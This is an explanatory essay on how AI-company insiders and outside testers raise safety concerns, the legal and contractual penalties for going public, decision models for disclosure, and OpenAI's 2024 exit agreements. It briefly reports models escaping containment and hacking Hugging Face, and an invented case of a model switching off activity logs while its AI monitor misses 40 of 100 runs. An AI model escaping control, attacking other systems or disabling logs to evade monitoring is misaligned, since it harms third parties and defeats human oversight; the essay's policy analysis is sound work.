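# How AI employees and companies raise safety concerns, and the penalties for doing so in public

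## Routes for raising a safety concern, and the penalties for going public

A whistleblower is a current or former insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, inside or outside the organisation. In artificial intelligence, most of these insiders are researchers and engineers at frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. Statutes identify frontier developers by the amount of computation they use in training. A company may also be in a whistleblower's position if it tests a developer's models under contract and finds a flaw that nobody else outside the developer has seen.

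In the United States, aviation, food safety, environmental protection, nuclear power and mining have had their own federal whistleblower laws for years (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025, *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*), but AI has none. The subject drew wide attention only in 2024, after the press reported on the exit agreements that OpenAI was pressing departing staff to sign. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked companies to let staff raise risks with regulators, independent experts and, if necessary, the public.

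### What insiders know and outsiders do not

The signatories of the letter wrote that AI companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do, how well the protective measures work, and how likely different kinds of harm are. Much of this information is test results. Before releasing a model, a developer checks, for example, whether it will help plan a cyberattack, and then largely decides for itself how much of the result to publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 index that scored 14 large developers on openness. They averaged 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about measures against those risks.

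Insiders know about incidents that outsiders can't detect. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face could notice that incident, but nobody outside a developer could notice a near miss contained on the developer's own machines. Insiders also know how the company trained a model and how its safeguards work, which companies guard as trade secrets.

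Outsiders who read a company's safety report also cannot tell whether the people who ran the tests agree with its conclusions. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives". A colleague then wrote in a group chat that employees had all been saying the same and "It's just public-facing now", according to The Irish Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

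Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one side knows facts the other cannot check. Wilson and colleagues think it is especially acute in AI, partly because even experts find the models hard to interpret and partly because government agencies employ few people with the technical background. It is worst for models that a company uses only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that a regulator may have the legal power to demand information about these systems but not know whom to ask or what to ask about. California has narrowed the gap a little. Its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to send the state confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, though the companies write the summaries themselves.

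### The four routes

Lawyers tend to count three routes. Wilson and colleagues distinguish disclosure to the employer, to a government body and to the public. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which sets minimum standards of whistleblower protection for member states, calls these internal reporting, external reporting and public disclosure. In AI, a fourth route is worth adding, which is reporting to an outside evaluator, an independent organisation that a developer admits to test its models or examine its practices. Wilson and colleagues would class such a report as public, since it leaves the company and does not go to the government, but in practice an evaluator can do much more with a test log than a newspaper reader can.

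**An internal channel** is a route inside the company, through a manager, a hotline, a safety committee or the board. The recipient can open the logs, rerun the test and hold back a launch, and confidential information stays inside the company. The Council of the EU encouraged people to start there so that problems are solved early and companies avoid undeserved reputational damage. Most people seem to do so anyway. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an appeal on the forum LessWrong, cites data from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which pays awards to people who report financial misconduct. Three-quarters of the recipients had first tried to resolve the matter internally. The figure covers only successful financial cases, so it is a loose guide to AI companies.

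Internal channels lack independence. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* pointed out in December 2025 that OpenAI's channel ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against the complaint. Boards typically work from managers' summaries and cannot easily check what those leave out. The person who reported may also hear nothing more. SB 53 tries to address this by requiring large frontier developers to run an anonymous channel and give monthly updates on the investigation. The EU directive requires companies with 50 or more workers to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within a further three months.

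**A regulatory channel** leads to a public authority with power over the matter. Depending on its statute, the authority can demand documents, question managers and impose fines while keeping the whistleblower's name secret. It cannot easily check technical claims about a model, because it has no access to the model and may have no staff who could test it. It may also be slow compared with the industry. Under the EU directive, an authority has three months to give feedback, or six in justified cases, and a developer can release a model in the meantime. Some employees also do not know that the route exists. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, one AI employee reported not knowing of any government mechanism and believing that using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement.

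**An outside evaluator** can often repeat the experiment, which the regulator cannot. But it has no power to stop a release, and it sees only what the developer chooses to show. Bommasani and colleagues want developers to disclose how much time and access an evaluator had, whether the developer paid for the work, and whether the contract restricted what the evaluator could reveal. Without those facts, a reader may mistake a short, paid and restricted test for strong evidence that the model is safe. Researchers who test models without an invitation risk bans or lawsuits, because many companies' terms of service forbid such work.

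**Public airing** means telling the press, social media or the general public, by name or anonymously. The public has no formal power over a developer but can put pressure on it. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that such pressure works partly because companies fear that their own staff will come to see them as villains, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He also thinks events now move too fast to wait for legislation. Wiblin advocates this kind of pressure, and his account of why it works is an opinion rather than a measured result. Still, one employee quoted by Wilson and colleagues similarly thought that an anonymous tip to journalists might work best for urgent and significant concerns, but wished for something more structured.

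The public is least able to check a safety concern, so it usually has to go by who is raising it. When David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 and criticised its safety culture, readers could not inspect what he had seen, but they could learn from his statement that he had led the writing of the company's safety reports. Zvi reproduces the statement in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*.

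### Dangers that break no law

Whistleblower law developed in response to wrongdoing such as fraud, theft and breaches of safety rules. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* calls California's general statute the most important existing protection for staff at frontier developers. The statute covers reports that an employer has violated a law or regulation, but not reports of serious danger where no rule forbids the conduct. This situation is common with a new technology, because legislators write rules after they have seen what goes wrong. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy, which could be plainly risky and still lawful.

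Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, consider a harder case. A company's routine safety test shows that its new model, after some manipulation by the user, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure and cost tens of millions of dollars. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, misstates the test results in public, and releases the model. Bullock and Arnold conclude that a prosecutor might find a charge after a disaster, but that it is "at the very least highly uncertain" whether the company's conduct is illegal. It is also highly uncertain whether the law would protect an employee who told a government agency.

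They wrote before SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, and the law changes part of the answer. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, it forbids large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and it protects employees who report such risks as well as those who report violations. The whistleblower lawyers Alexis Ronickher and Isabel Rothberg, writing in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), summarise a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. Damage in the tens of millions falls far short of that, so unless the attacks on infrastructure also threatened lives on that scale, the employee in the hypothetical would still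 be unsure of her position. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover "substantial and specific" dangers without a numerical threshold. It was still pending in November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### The penalties

Retaliation is harm inflicted because someone raised a concern. The EU directive lists fifteen forms, from dismissal to psychiatric referral, and most fall under one of three headings.

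Contractual penalties follow from something the person signed. The company may sue for breach, demand money back or withhold vested equity (shares or share-like units the employee has already earned). Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, put nearly $2 million at risk by refusing to sign an agreement, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Employment penalties include dismissal, demotion, a lower wage or a bad appraisal. Reputational penalties, which outlast the job, include poor references, ostracism and blacklisting, where companies in a sector share a formal or informal understanding not to hire someone.

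Two kinds of contract term matter most, and people often confuse them. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) forbids revealing confidential information. A typical sentence might read:

> "The Employee shall not disclose the Company's confidential information, including unpublished test results, to any third party."

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism:

> "The Employee shall not make any statement that disparages the Company, its products or its officers."

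An NDA bars employees from disclosing secret information, while a non-disparagement clause bars them from making negative statements. An employee who posts an unpublished test result breaks only the NDA, even if the post praises the company. One who comments on a newspaper report about the company by calling its managers reckless breaks only the non-disparagement clause, even if every fact was already public. The federal *Speak Out Act* (2022), which concerns only sexual assault and harassment disputes, also defines the two separately, and under the U.S. Code a non-disparagement clause is one that bars a "negative statement" about another party. As Bullock and Arnold observe, the threat of a lawsuit can keep someone quiet even if the company would eventually lose.

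Employment penalties are harder to identify, because an employer can nearly always give another reason. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and denied any link with her objections; she denies the discrimination. Almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case, which Sayidali and colleagues see as a warning to other staff, though nobody outside the company could rule it out either. Milder penalties are even harder to identify. An employee in the survey that Wilson and colleagues quote expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" from using official channels.

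Going public usually exposes a person to all three kinds of penalty at once. A named speaker gives up the confidentiality that an internal or regulatory report can offer, and also loses some legal protection. Wilson and colleagues explain that the whistleblower exemption in the US Defend Trade Secrets Act covers disclosures to government officials, to an attorney or in a sealed court filing, but not to the media.

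### An invented example: the researcher and the evaluator

Dana is a researcher at a frontier developer. Her company is about to release a model that can work on a computer by itself for hours. To monitor the model, the company relies on a second AI system that reads its actions and alerts a person if something looks wrong. Dana stages 100 runs in which the model switches off the computer's activity log, and the monitor misses 40 of them. Her manager reads the result and decides to ship on schedule. He says that access controls will limit any damage. He may be right, but Dana has not seen the tests of those controls and can't judge. The company promises monitoring in its published safety policy but sets no minimum detection rate, and Dana knows of no law that requires one.

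She could bypass her manager and go to the safety committee, which can open her logs and delay the release, but its chair reports to the executive who set the launch date. She could write to a regulator, which can keep her name secret and ask for documents, but it has no copy of the model and she cannot tell it which rule the company has broken. An outside evaluator could repeat her experiment within days and say whether the 40 misses are real. But if the company has not authorised her to share the logs, sending them would breach her NDA and she could lose her job. Common Dreams' *Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. She could also post her finding online and reach a wide audience by evening. Without the logs, readers would have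 only her word against the company's assurance about access controls, but publishing them would breach her NDA and might teach strangers how to get past the monitor.

Now suppose that Halden, a testing firm with twelve employees, finds the same 40 misses while examining the model under contract. The contract makes the results confidential and requires the developer's written consent for publication. Halden can report to its contact at the developer and ask that the board see the result. It can also approach a regulator if the contract and the law allow it. If it publishes without consent, it faces a lawsuit and the loss of its fee, and the developer can decline to hire it again. Other developers may then hesitate to give Halden access to their unreleased models. The EU directive counts the early cancellation of a contract for goods or services as retaliation, but it defines a reporting person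 as a natural person, so any protection for Halden would have to come through the employee who made the report. Staying silent also puts Halden's reputation at greater risk than Dana's, because its business depends on outsiders believing its findings. If the flaw later causes harm, people will ask why a firm that had tested the model gave no warning.

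## When speaking publicly is worth its cost, in theory

Posting her finding about the monitor will probably harm Dana more than using a quieter route would, and it may harm other people too. So posting is better for society only if the added benefit of publicity, compared with the best quieter route, outweighs the added harm.

### The disclosure inequality

One can write this comparison as an inequality. Going public is worth it for society if

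p × Δq × L > (1 − p) × F + c

where p is the probability that the concern is right, and Δq ("delta q") is the added chance of averting the harm compared with the best quieter route. L is the loss if the harm happens, F is the cost of a false alarm or a leaked secret, and c is the speaker's own cost in lost pay, legal fees and damaged prospects.

Suppose Dana thinks there is a 5% chance that the flaw will lead to a disaster costing $1 trillion. A false alarm would cost $100 million, and speaking would cost her $2 million. (The figures are invented, though $2 million is close to what Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI.) If publicity raises the chance of averting the disaster by two percentage points, the expected gain is 0.05 × 0.02 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion. The expected cost is 0.95 × $100 million plus $2 million, or $97 million. Speaking would therefore benefit society in expectation, even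 though she is 95% likely to be wrong.

If publicity adds only a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of averting the disaster, the expected gain falls to $50 million and the quieter route is better. This can happen even if publicity works very well. For example, if a newspaper story would avert the disaster 30% of the time and a letter to the regulator 29.9% of the time, Δq is only 0.001. With these figures, the break-even Δq is about 0.002.

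The formula simplifies by counting F only when the concern is wrong, although a leaked secret does damage either way. At a p of 5%, counting the full $100 million in both cases only raises the expected cost from $97 million to $102 million. What Dana reveals matters much more. If she publishes logs that teach strangers how to defeat the monitor, F might be $10 billion, and the expected cost of about $9.5 billion would far exceed the gain. She might avoid most of that cost by publishing the number of misses without the method. Δq can also be negative, for example if the company responds to a leak by hiding test results from its own safety staff.

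### Which inputs nobody can measure

Dana can estimate c fairly well from her salary, her shares and a lawyer's advice, but c is the smallest item in the sum. She cannot measure p, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to calculate a frequency from, and she has seen only part of the evidence. She cannot measure Δq either, because it compares what happens with what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can observe the latter. L may include deaths, and people disagree about whether and how to put a monetary value on them. F is partly visible in a delayed launch or a fall in the company's value, but the damage from a leaked secret may take years to appear.

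Errors in p, Δq and L multiply. If each is a third of the value Dana assumed, the expected gain falls from $1 billion to $37 million, and she should keep to the quieter route. Anyone can also inflate the left side by assuming a big enough catastrophe, so a huge L shouldn't settle the matter by itself.

The inequality is more useful for finding out what people disagree about. Dana and her manager may agree about how bad a disaster would be but disagree about p, because he thinks access controls make a disaster very unlikely. The company could narrow that disagreement by showing her the tests of those controls. More test results would not help if they disagreed about Δq because one of them doubted that the safety committee would listen.

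### Who pays and who gains

Dana bears all of c but almost none of L. A loss of $1 trillion, spread evenly over eight billion people, comes to $125 each. Her share of the expected gain from speaking is 0.05 × 0.02 × $125, or about 12 cents, against a personal cost of $2 million. For society, speaking would remain worthwhile until c reached about $900 million. A purely self-interested employee would therefore stay silent in nearly every case where speaking would be worthwhile for society.

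Economic models of whistleblowing start from similar assumptions. In *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2015), an employee who reports bears a personal cost, which covers ostracism, psychological strain and worse job prospects. She can also make a false report that has some chance of succeeding. The personal cost and the false report correspond roughly to c and F. *Whistle Blowing* presents a formal model built around the US False Claims Act, which lets private people sue over fraud against the government and keep part of the money recovered. It also finds a gap between social and private incentives.

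Rewards can close some of this gap, but they may move the penalty to the hiring stage. *Whistle‐blowing and the incentive to hire* (2024) models employers who consider the risk of a future report when choosing whom to hire. A firm that expects a safety researcher to report it might not hire her. Rewards also fit AI poorly because many existing programmes pay a share of the fine or the recovered money, and there is none to share when a danger breaks no law.

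People do speak publicly, so many of them must care about something other than money. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examined 30 cases chosen at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, and found an apparently moral motive in at least 87% of them and a financial one in 27%. Whistleblowers have a reason to describe their motives favorably, which Beri and Baker tried to correct for by comparing several accounts of each case. But the sample contains only well-known people whose reports succeeded, so we cannot infer from it what motivates a typical employee.

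The best whistleblower policy depends on why people blow the whistle, according to Heyes and Kapur's *An economic model of whistle-blower policy* (2009). They modelled how whistleblowers would behave under competing psychological theories, then asked how often a regulator should follow up tips and how heavily it should punish the wrongdoing it finds. In general, the best policy involves neither the maximum penalty nor routine pursuit of every tip, even if following up a tip costs nothing.

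The theories lead to different policies because they assume different motives for reporting. An engineer who wants to clear her conscience may report regardless of what the regulator does next. If she wants to prevent a disaster, she will report only if she expects the regulator to act, so a regulator with no technical staff will not get her tip. If she wants to hurt a manager, she has more reason to report as the penalties for wrongdoing rise, so heavier penalties may bring in more bad tips. Many AI safety staff took their jobs because they were worried about catastrophe, so the regulator's competence could matter more in AI than the size of any reward. That is a guess about their motives, though, and Heyes and Kapur's result is a reason to check such a guess before basing policy on it.

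### Leaving and complaining

An employee who disagrees with her company has options besides public accusation and silence. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished exit, or leaving an organisation, from voice, or trying to change it by complaining. Someone loyal to an organisation will put up with more before leaving and spend longer trying to improve it.

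Hirschman saw that exit and voice can help or hinder each other. A manager has more reason to listen to a researcher who could easily leave. But if leaving is too easy, the people who care most about quality go first, and the organisation loses its best critics. Skilled AI researchers can usually find other work, so they may lose little by leaving apart from the shares they give up. A safety team can then lose its most worried members one at a time without anybody outside learning why. A non-disparagement clause makes this more likely because it penalises people for criticising the company after they leave.

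The possibility of going public can also make internal channels work better. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* argues that employees' threat to go to an outside agency if managers do nothing deters corporate crime. It also warns that an excessive reward for outside reports can tempt employees to skip internal reporting. The same reasoning should apply to the press. If managers fix Dana's monitor because they know she could go public, that option has helped even though she never used it. If a company removed the threat, its safety committee might become less attentive. The inequality leaves out this effect because it covers one disclosure at a time and treats the quality of the quieter routes as fixed.

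### What outsiders can learn from a resignation or from silence

Outsiders cannot inspect Dana's logs, but they can see whether she resigns. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that her company's model is dangerous. Suppose also that an insider who knows the truth and would lose a lot of money by leaving has a 30% chance of resigning if the model is dangerous and a 3% chance if it is safe. Among 1,000 such cases, 100 models are dangerous and lead to 30 resignations, and 900 are safe and lead to 27. Since 30 of the 57 resignations involve dangerous models, a resignation should raise outsiders' estimate from 10% to about 53%. Of the 943 insiders who stay, 70 work on dangerous models, so staying should lower the estimate to about 7%.

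The resignation is persuasive because of what the employee gives up. Economists call such an act a costly signal, because the loss would be too great for someone who did not believe the message. An anonymous complaint involves no such loss, so insiders might make one half the time when the danger is real and a quarter of the time when it isn't. By the same arithmetic, the complaint raises the estimated probability of danger only to 18%.

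Heavier penalties do not necessarily keep the public better informed. If a heavier penalty cuts both resignation rates to a tenth, a resignation is as persuasive as before, but it happens in fewer than 6 per 1,000 cases instead of 57. An employee's decision to stay lowers the estimate only from 10% to 9.8%. Under a fully effective gag, nobody speaks in either case, so silence gives outsiders no information and their estimate should stay at 10%. If the gag is secret, outsiders will wrongly lower their estimate to 7% because they will think the silence is voluntary.

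The calculation so far assumes a single insider, but a safety team has many. Suppose ten people know the truth and each decides independently whether to resign, with the same probabilities as before. If none of them resigns, the chance of danger falls below half a percent. If exactly one resigns, it falls to about 6%, which is lower than before anyone left, because nine others saw the same evidence and stayed. But this holds only if the nine were free to leave. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, outsiders could not tell how many of his colleagues had seen what he had seen, or what they would have lost by following him. The true resignation rates are also unknown, and people leave for better offers as well as for reasons of conscience. Outsiders can reasonably ask questions after a resignation, but they can't infer from it how large the danger is.

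Companies can also be silent, but their silence supports the opposite inference. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that buyers should be suspicious of a seller who withholds information he could prove. In Milgrom's paper, *Good News and Bad News*, buyers expect whatever a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product.

Suppose five developers have models with safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, where 5 is the safest, and none of them can fake a published score. If everyone stayed silent, readers would assume each model had the average score, 3. The developers with 4 and 5 would then gain by publishing. Readers would infer that a silent developer had 1, 2 or 3, for an average of 2, so the one with 3 would publish as well. The average among the silent would now be 1.5, so the developer with 2 would also publish. Only the developer with 1 would stay silent,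 and readers could infer its score from its silence.

If this worked in practice, there would be less need for whistleblowers. But it depends on readers knowing that the company has a score, and on the company being able to publish it with little downside. A developer that has published no test of a certain danger may never have run one, or it may say that the result would help competitors or attackers, which is sometimes true. As long as such innocent explanations are available, readers can't be sure whether a silent company has bad news. Requiring developers to list the tests they had run, even without the results, would remove the first explanation.

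### The unilateralist's curse and its reverse

So far Dana has been deciding alone. Suppose instead that ten people at her company know the same secret, that disclosing it would do more harm than good, and that each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to disclose it. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them discloses the secret.

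Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, several people could each take an action on behalf of everybody. Each estimates the action's value with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. None of them is selfish or biased, but the action is taken whenever the highest estimate is positive, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful action to be good, the chance that somebody acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. (This p is different from Dana's p in the inequality.) If the true value lies one standard deviation of the error below zero, the chance that at least one of four people acts is about 50%.

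Bostrom and colleagues' historical examples include the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an explosive chain reaction and at first vowed to tell no one. When war broke out he confided in colleagues, because he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, and this set off the British atomic project. He later thought he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues do not claim that he was wrong to speak, but nobody could undo his disclosure.

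They suggest that people who could act share their evidence, take a vote or defer to an existing institution. Someone who cannot consult the others can set a higher bar for acting by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged against it. In one version of the model, the best bar for four people is one standard deviation above zero. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, stresses that the curse does not affect people who make this adjustment properly.

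Inside an AI company this allowance is hard to make. If nine colleagues have seen the same test and said nothing, Dana should ask whether they know something that she doesn't. But they may be silent because they are afraid or signed an agreement not to speak, in which case their silence is no evidence that she is wrong. If she asks them, she might reveal herself as a likely leaker before she has decided anything. A vote would also leave the decision to colleagues who own shares in the company and give no say to the people who would suffer the disaster. Bostrom et al. raise a similar worry and consider whether a vote should include everyone the action would affect.

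The opposite of the curse can also happen, when nobody makes a disclosure that would prevent great harm. Suppose fear of the penalties means that each of the ten insiders speaks with a probability of only 5%. By the same arithmetic, there is about a 60% chance that nobody speaks. Bostrom and colleagues expect that somebody will nearly always carry out a good initiative. That follows in their model because acting carries no penalty and each person is more likely than not to recognise a good action. If ten people each act with a probability of one half, at least one of them will almost always act. But a personal cost of $2 million can push the probability far below one half. For a 90% chance that somebody speaks, each of the ten would have to speak with a probability of about 21%.

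Bostrom and colleagues admit that their advice can do harm where something else already holds people back. They accept that Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have kept quiet if he had imagined a vote among everyone with the same access. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another post in the same debate, cites their concession that conformity might not have improved history on balance. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the failures. Neither side has counted cases, so the historical evidence is still inconclusive.

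It is also unclear which problem is worse in AI. If both of the 5% figures held at the same company, a secret would come out 40% of the time whether or not it should, and outsiders could not use a disclosure to judge whether the danger was real. Raising the penalties would reduce both wrong and right disclosures. A better remedy is a confidential report to someone who can check the claim. More than 5% of insiders might be willing to make one, because they would risk less, and the recipient can discard a mistaken report before it does any damage. But if the recipient is incompetent or unwilling to act, insiders must still choose between going public and staying silent.

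### The case for discretion

There are some good arguments for confidentiality at AI companies. A company will invest less in training methods if any employee can give them away. In *Corporate whistleblowing*, Novakovic (2023) accepts that firms have valid reasons to protect their products from competitors. She adds that an employee who signs a confidentiality agreement has made a promise. Even if breaking it is justified, the employee may still owe something to the people she let down, including colleagues who may lose their jobs because of the disclosure.

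Security is a stronger argument against speaking publicly, because describing a flaw can show people how to exploit it and harm strangers. In the late 1970s, as Bostrom and colleagues recount, staff at the *Progressive* magazine pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works and published it. They believed that secrecy was letting a small elite decide nuclear policy, and that public scrutiny was worth the risk of helping more countries build the weapon. Whether or not they were right, their readers included people who wanted to build one. An AI researcher who publishes a way past a model's safeguards likewise cannot choose who reads it.

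Speaking publicly can reduce candid debate inside a company, and this harm is the hardest to see. Safety teams depend on people writing down half-formed worries, many of which turn out to be wrong. If staff expect their messages to appear in a newspaper, they may write fewer of them, and managers may restrict who can read test results. Future dangers will then be harder to find. *Inspiring Others to Ethical Action*, an article by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, points out that both the accusation and the retaliation injure people and can damage working relationships.

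The strength of these arguments depends on what the speaker reveals. They are strong arguments against publishing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a working attack or a colleague's tentative note, but much weaker ones against simply stating that a company launched a model after its own monitor had failed a test. Staff candour also depends on whether managers act on warnings. Staff who have watched managers ignore one warning after another will stop writing them, whether or not anyone leaks.

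### When going public is permissible and when it is a duty

We can use the inequality to judge what is best for society, but not what Dana owes to anyone. Few people would say that she must give up $2 million whenever the sum is positive. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, observes that public whistleblowing raises more ethical questions than reporting to an employer or an authority, including whether the personal risks put it beyond the call of duty.

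*Whistleblowing and Professional Responsibility*, by the philosopher Sissela Bok (1980), explains why speaking publicly needs justification. It treats the whistleblower's choice as a conflict between public and private good, and identifies three elements in the act: dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation against particular people. Each brings its own obligation. A dissenter should get the facts right, someone who breaks a loyalty should try other remedies first, and an accuser should be fair to the accused. Ronald Duska disagrees about loyalty. He argues, according to a summary in an Oxford University Press textbook guide, that a company isn't the kind of thing to which anyone can owe loyalty. Even if he is right, Dana may still owe something to her colleagues.

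The business ethicist Richard De George proposed the best-known conditions, which Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, gives in De George's own words. An engineer may go public about a product's safety if

- the product will do serious and considerable harm,
- she has told her superiors of her concerns, and
- she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

She has a duty to go public only if, in addition,

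- she has documented evidence that would convince "a reasonable, impartial observer" that she is right and the company wrong, and
- there is strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

Summaries sometimes mix De George's conditions for when whistleblowing is permitted with those for when it is obligatory. Novakovic, for example, lists documented evidence as a condition for permission, which would forbid many warnings that De George allows.

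These conditions fit a car with a faulty fuel tank better than a 5% chance of catastrophe. Dana's case fails the first condition if we read it literally, since she does not believe that the model *will* do serious harm. But it would be odd if she may warn people about a defect that is certain to injure a hundred customers but not about a 5% chance of a disaster that kills thousands. The condition makes more sense if it covers serious risks as well as certain harms.

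The demand for documented evidence is still reasonable if the documents only have to establish the risk. Dana cannot prove that there will be a disaster, but she can prove that the monitor missed 40 of 100 runs, and an impartial engineer could agree that this is too many for a system the company relies on. However, her documents are logs that her NDA may forbid her to share, so a strict demand for documents would reward companies for locking them away. An evaluator or regulator who can request the logs reduces this problem, because Dana then only has to say where to look.

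The requirement for strong evidence of success is harder to defend. With a Δq of 0.02, publicity will almost certainly not prevent the disaster, so Dana has no duty to speak under De George's rule, even though speaking has a net value to society of about $900 million. The requirement may be acceptable as a limit on what morality can require of one person, but it is a poor guide for legislators, who could reduce the penalties for speaking instead of asking people to be heroic.

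Exhausting the internal channels is usually sensible, because the employee loses little and may learn that she is wrong. But it can take too long. Novakovic describes Jeff Morris, who spent five years trying to get Commonwealth Bank of Australia and the financial regulator to deal with harmful advice to elderly customers before he went to the media in 2013. In five years an AI developer may release several generations of models. If Dana's company launches in two weeks and her complaint takes three months, she will get an answer too late to prevent the harm. Her complaint may also prompt managers to cut off her access to the evidence.

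TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a softer version, in which the employee must use internal procedures only as far as is reasonable given the danger to others and her own safety. The Council of Europe has recommended legal protection for disclosure to the media where internal channels do not exist, have failed or could not reasonably be expected to work. Some laws also make public disclosure easier when the danger is grave. The Council's principles protect people who had reasonable grounds to believe what they reported, even if it turns out to be false. Without that protection, hardly anyone could safely report a danger that has a 5% chance of materialising. So an employee should try the internal channels that can produce a response before the harm occurs, but she need not wait for the others.

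Michael Davis, another philosopher of engineering, argued in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing* (1996) that the standard theory is inconsistent with what we know about actual whistleblowers. His test case was Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who testified to the presidential commission on the *Challenger* disaster. The shuttle had already exploded, so his testimony could not prevent that harm. Davis instead held that the purpose of speaking is to avoid complicity. On his account, an employee has a duty to speak if she justifiably and correctly believes that her organisation is doing serious moral wrong and that her own work will contribute to it unless she reveals it. Defenders of the standard theory reply that Davis misread it.

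The two theories can lead to different conclusions about AI cases. Davis's account doesn't require Dana to show that publicity would work. If her company tells customers that its monitor is reliable and uses her research to support the claim, she is contributing to a deception, whether or not a disaster follows. But if her manager honestly believes that the access controls are enough, and says so openly, it is hard to call the launch a serious moral wrong. Davis's account then gives her no duty to speak, even if the stakes are enormous, while De George's conditions would still permit her to speak once she had gone to the board. Under Davis's account, the testing firm Halden may be in a more difficult position than Dana, because its reputation helps sell the model if the developer advertises that Halden tested it and leaves out the 40 misses.

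## What contracts and company policies let AI employees say

Whether or not Dana has a duty to speak, she will want to know what she has agreed not to say. Her employment contract and any exit agreement bind her, whereas a whistleblowing policy is mostly a promise the company makes to its staff. She can't learn from a published policy what happens to people who rely on it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

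The best-known contract terms in the industry are those OpenAI gave departing staff until May 2024. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed them on 17 May. In her first report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, she described an agreement that forbade former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

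In a letter with their termination papers, OpenAI told people that they were "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep any vested units, the form its equity took. (A release of claims is a promise not to sue over past events.) In two cases that Vox examined, the papers expired after only seven days, and OpenAI resisted when people asked for more time to find a lawyer. A company would normally have to offer something, such as severance pay, in exchange for a former employee's silence, but OpenAI offered people equity they had already earned.

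Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left. He had left by 18 April 2024, according to *OpenAI Exodus*, a round-up of departures posted online, because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people). He estimated that the equity he was risking made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain free to speak critically, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. The confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined still restricted him.

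The secrecy clause made the agreement hard to discover, because people who signed it could not explain their silence. William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment safety team, resigned in February 2024. When someone asked him why, he replied "no comment", and outsiders could not tell whether he had signed something or had nothing to add. Kokotajlo had not signed, so he could say publicly what he had given up.

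Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded quickly to Piper's report. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces his statement that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He added that he had not known about it and should have. The following week Vox obtained company documents with his signature and those of other senior executives, which, as Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* observed, suggested that he did know. His account could still be true, since a signature doesn't prove that he had read or remembered the clause. That OpenAI never took back anyone's equity is a weak defense, because the company had no need to carry out the threat against people it had persuaded to sign.

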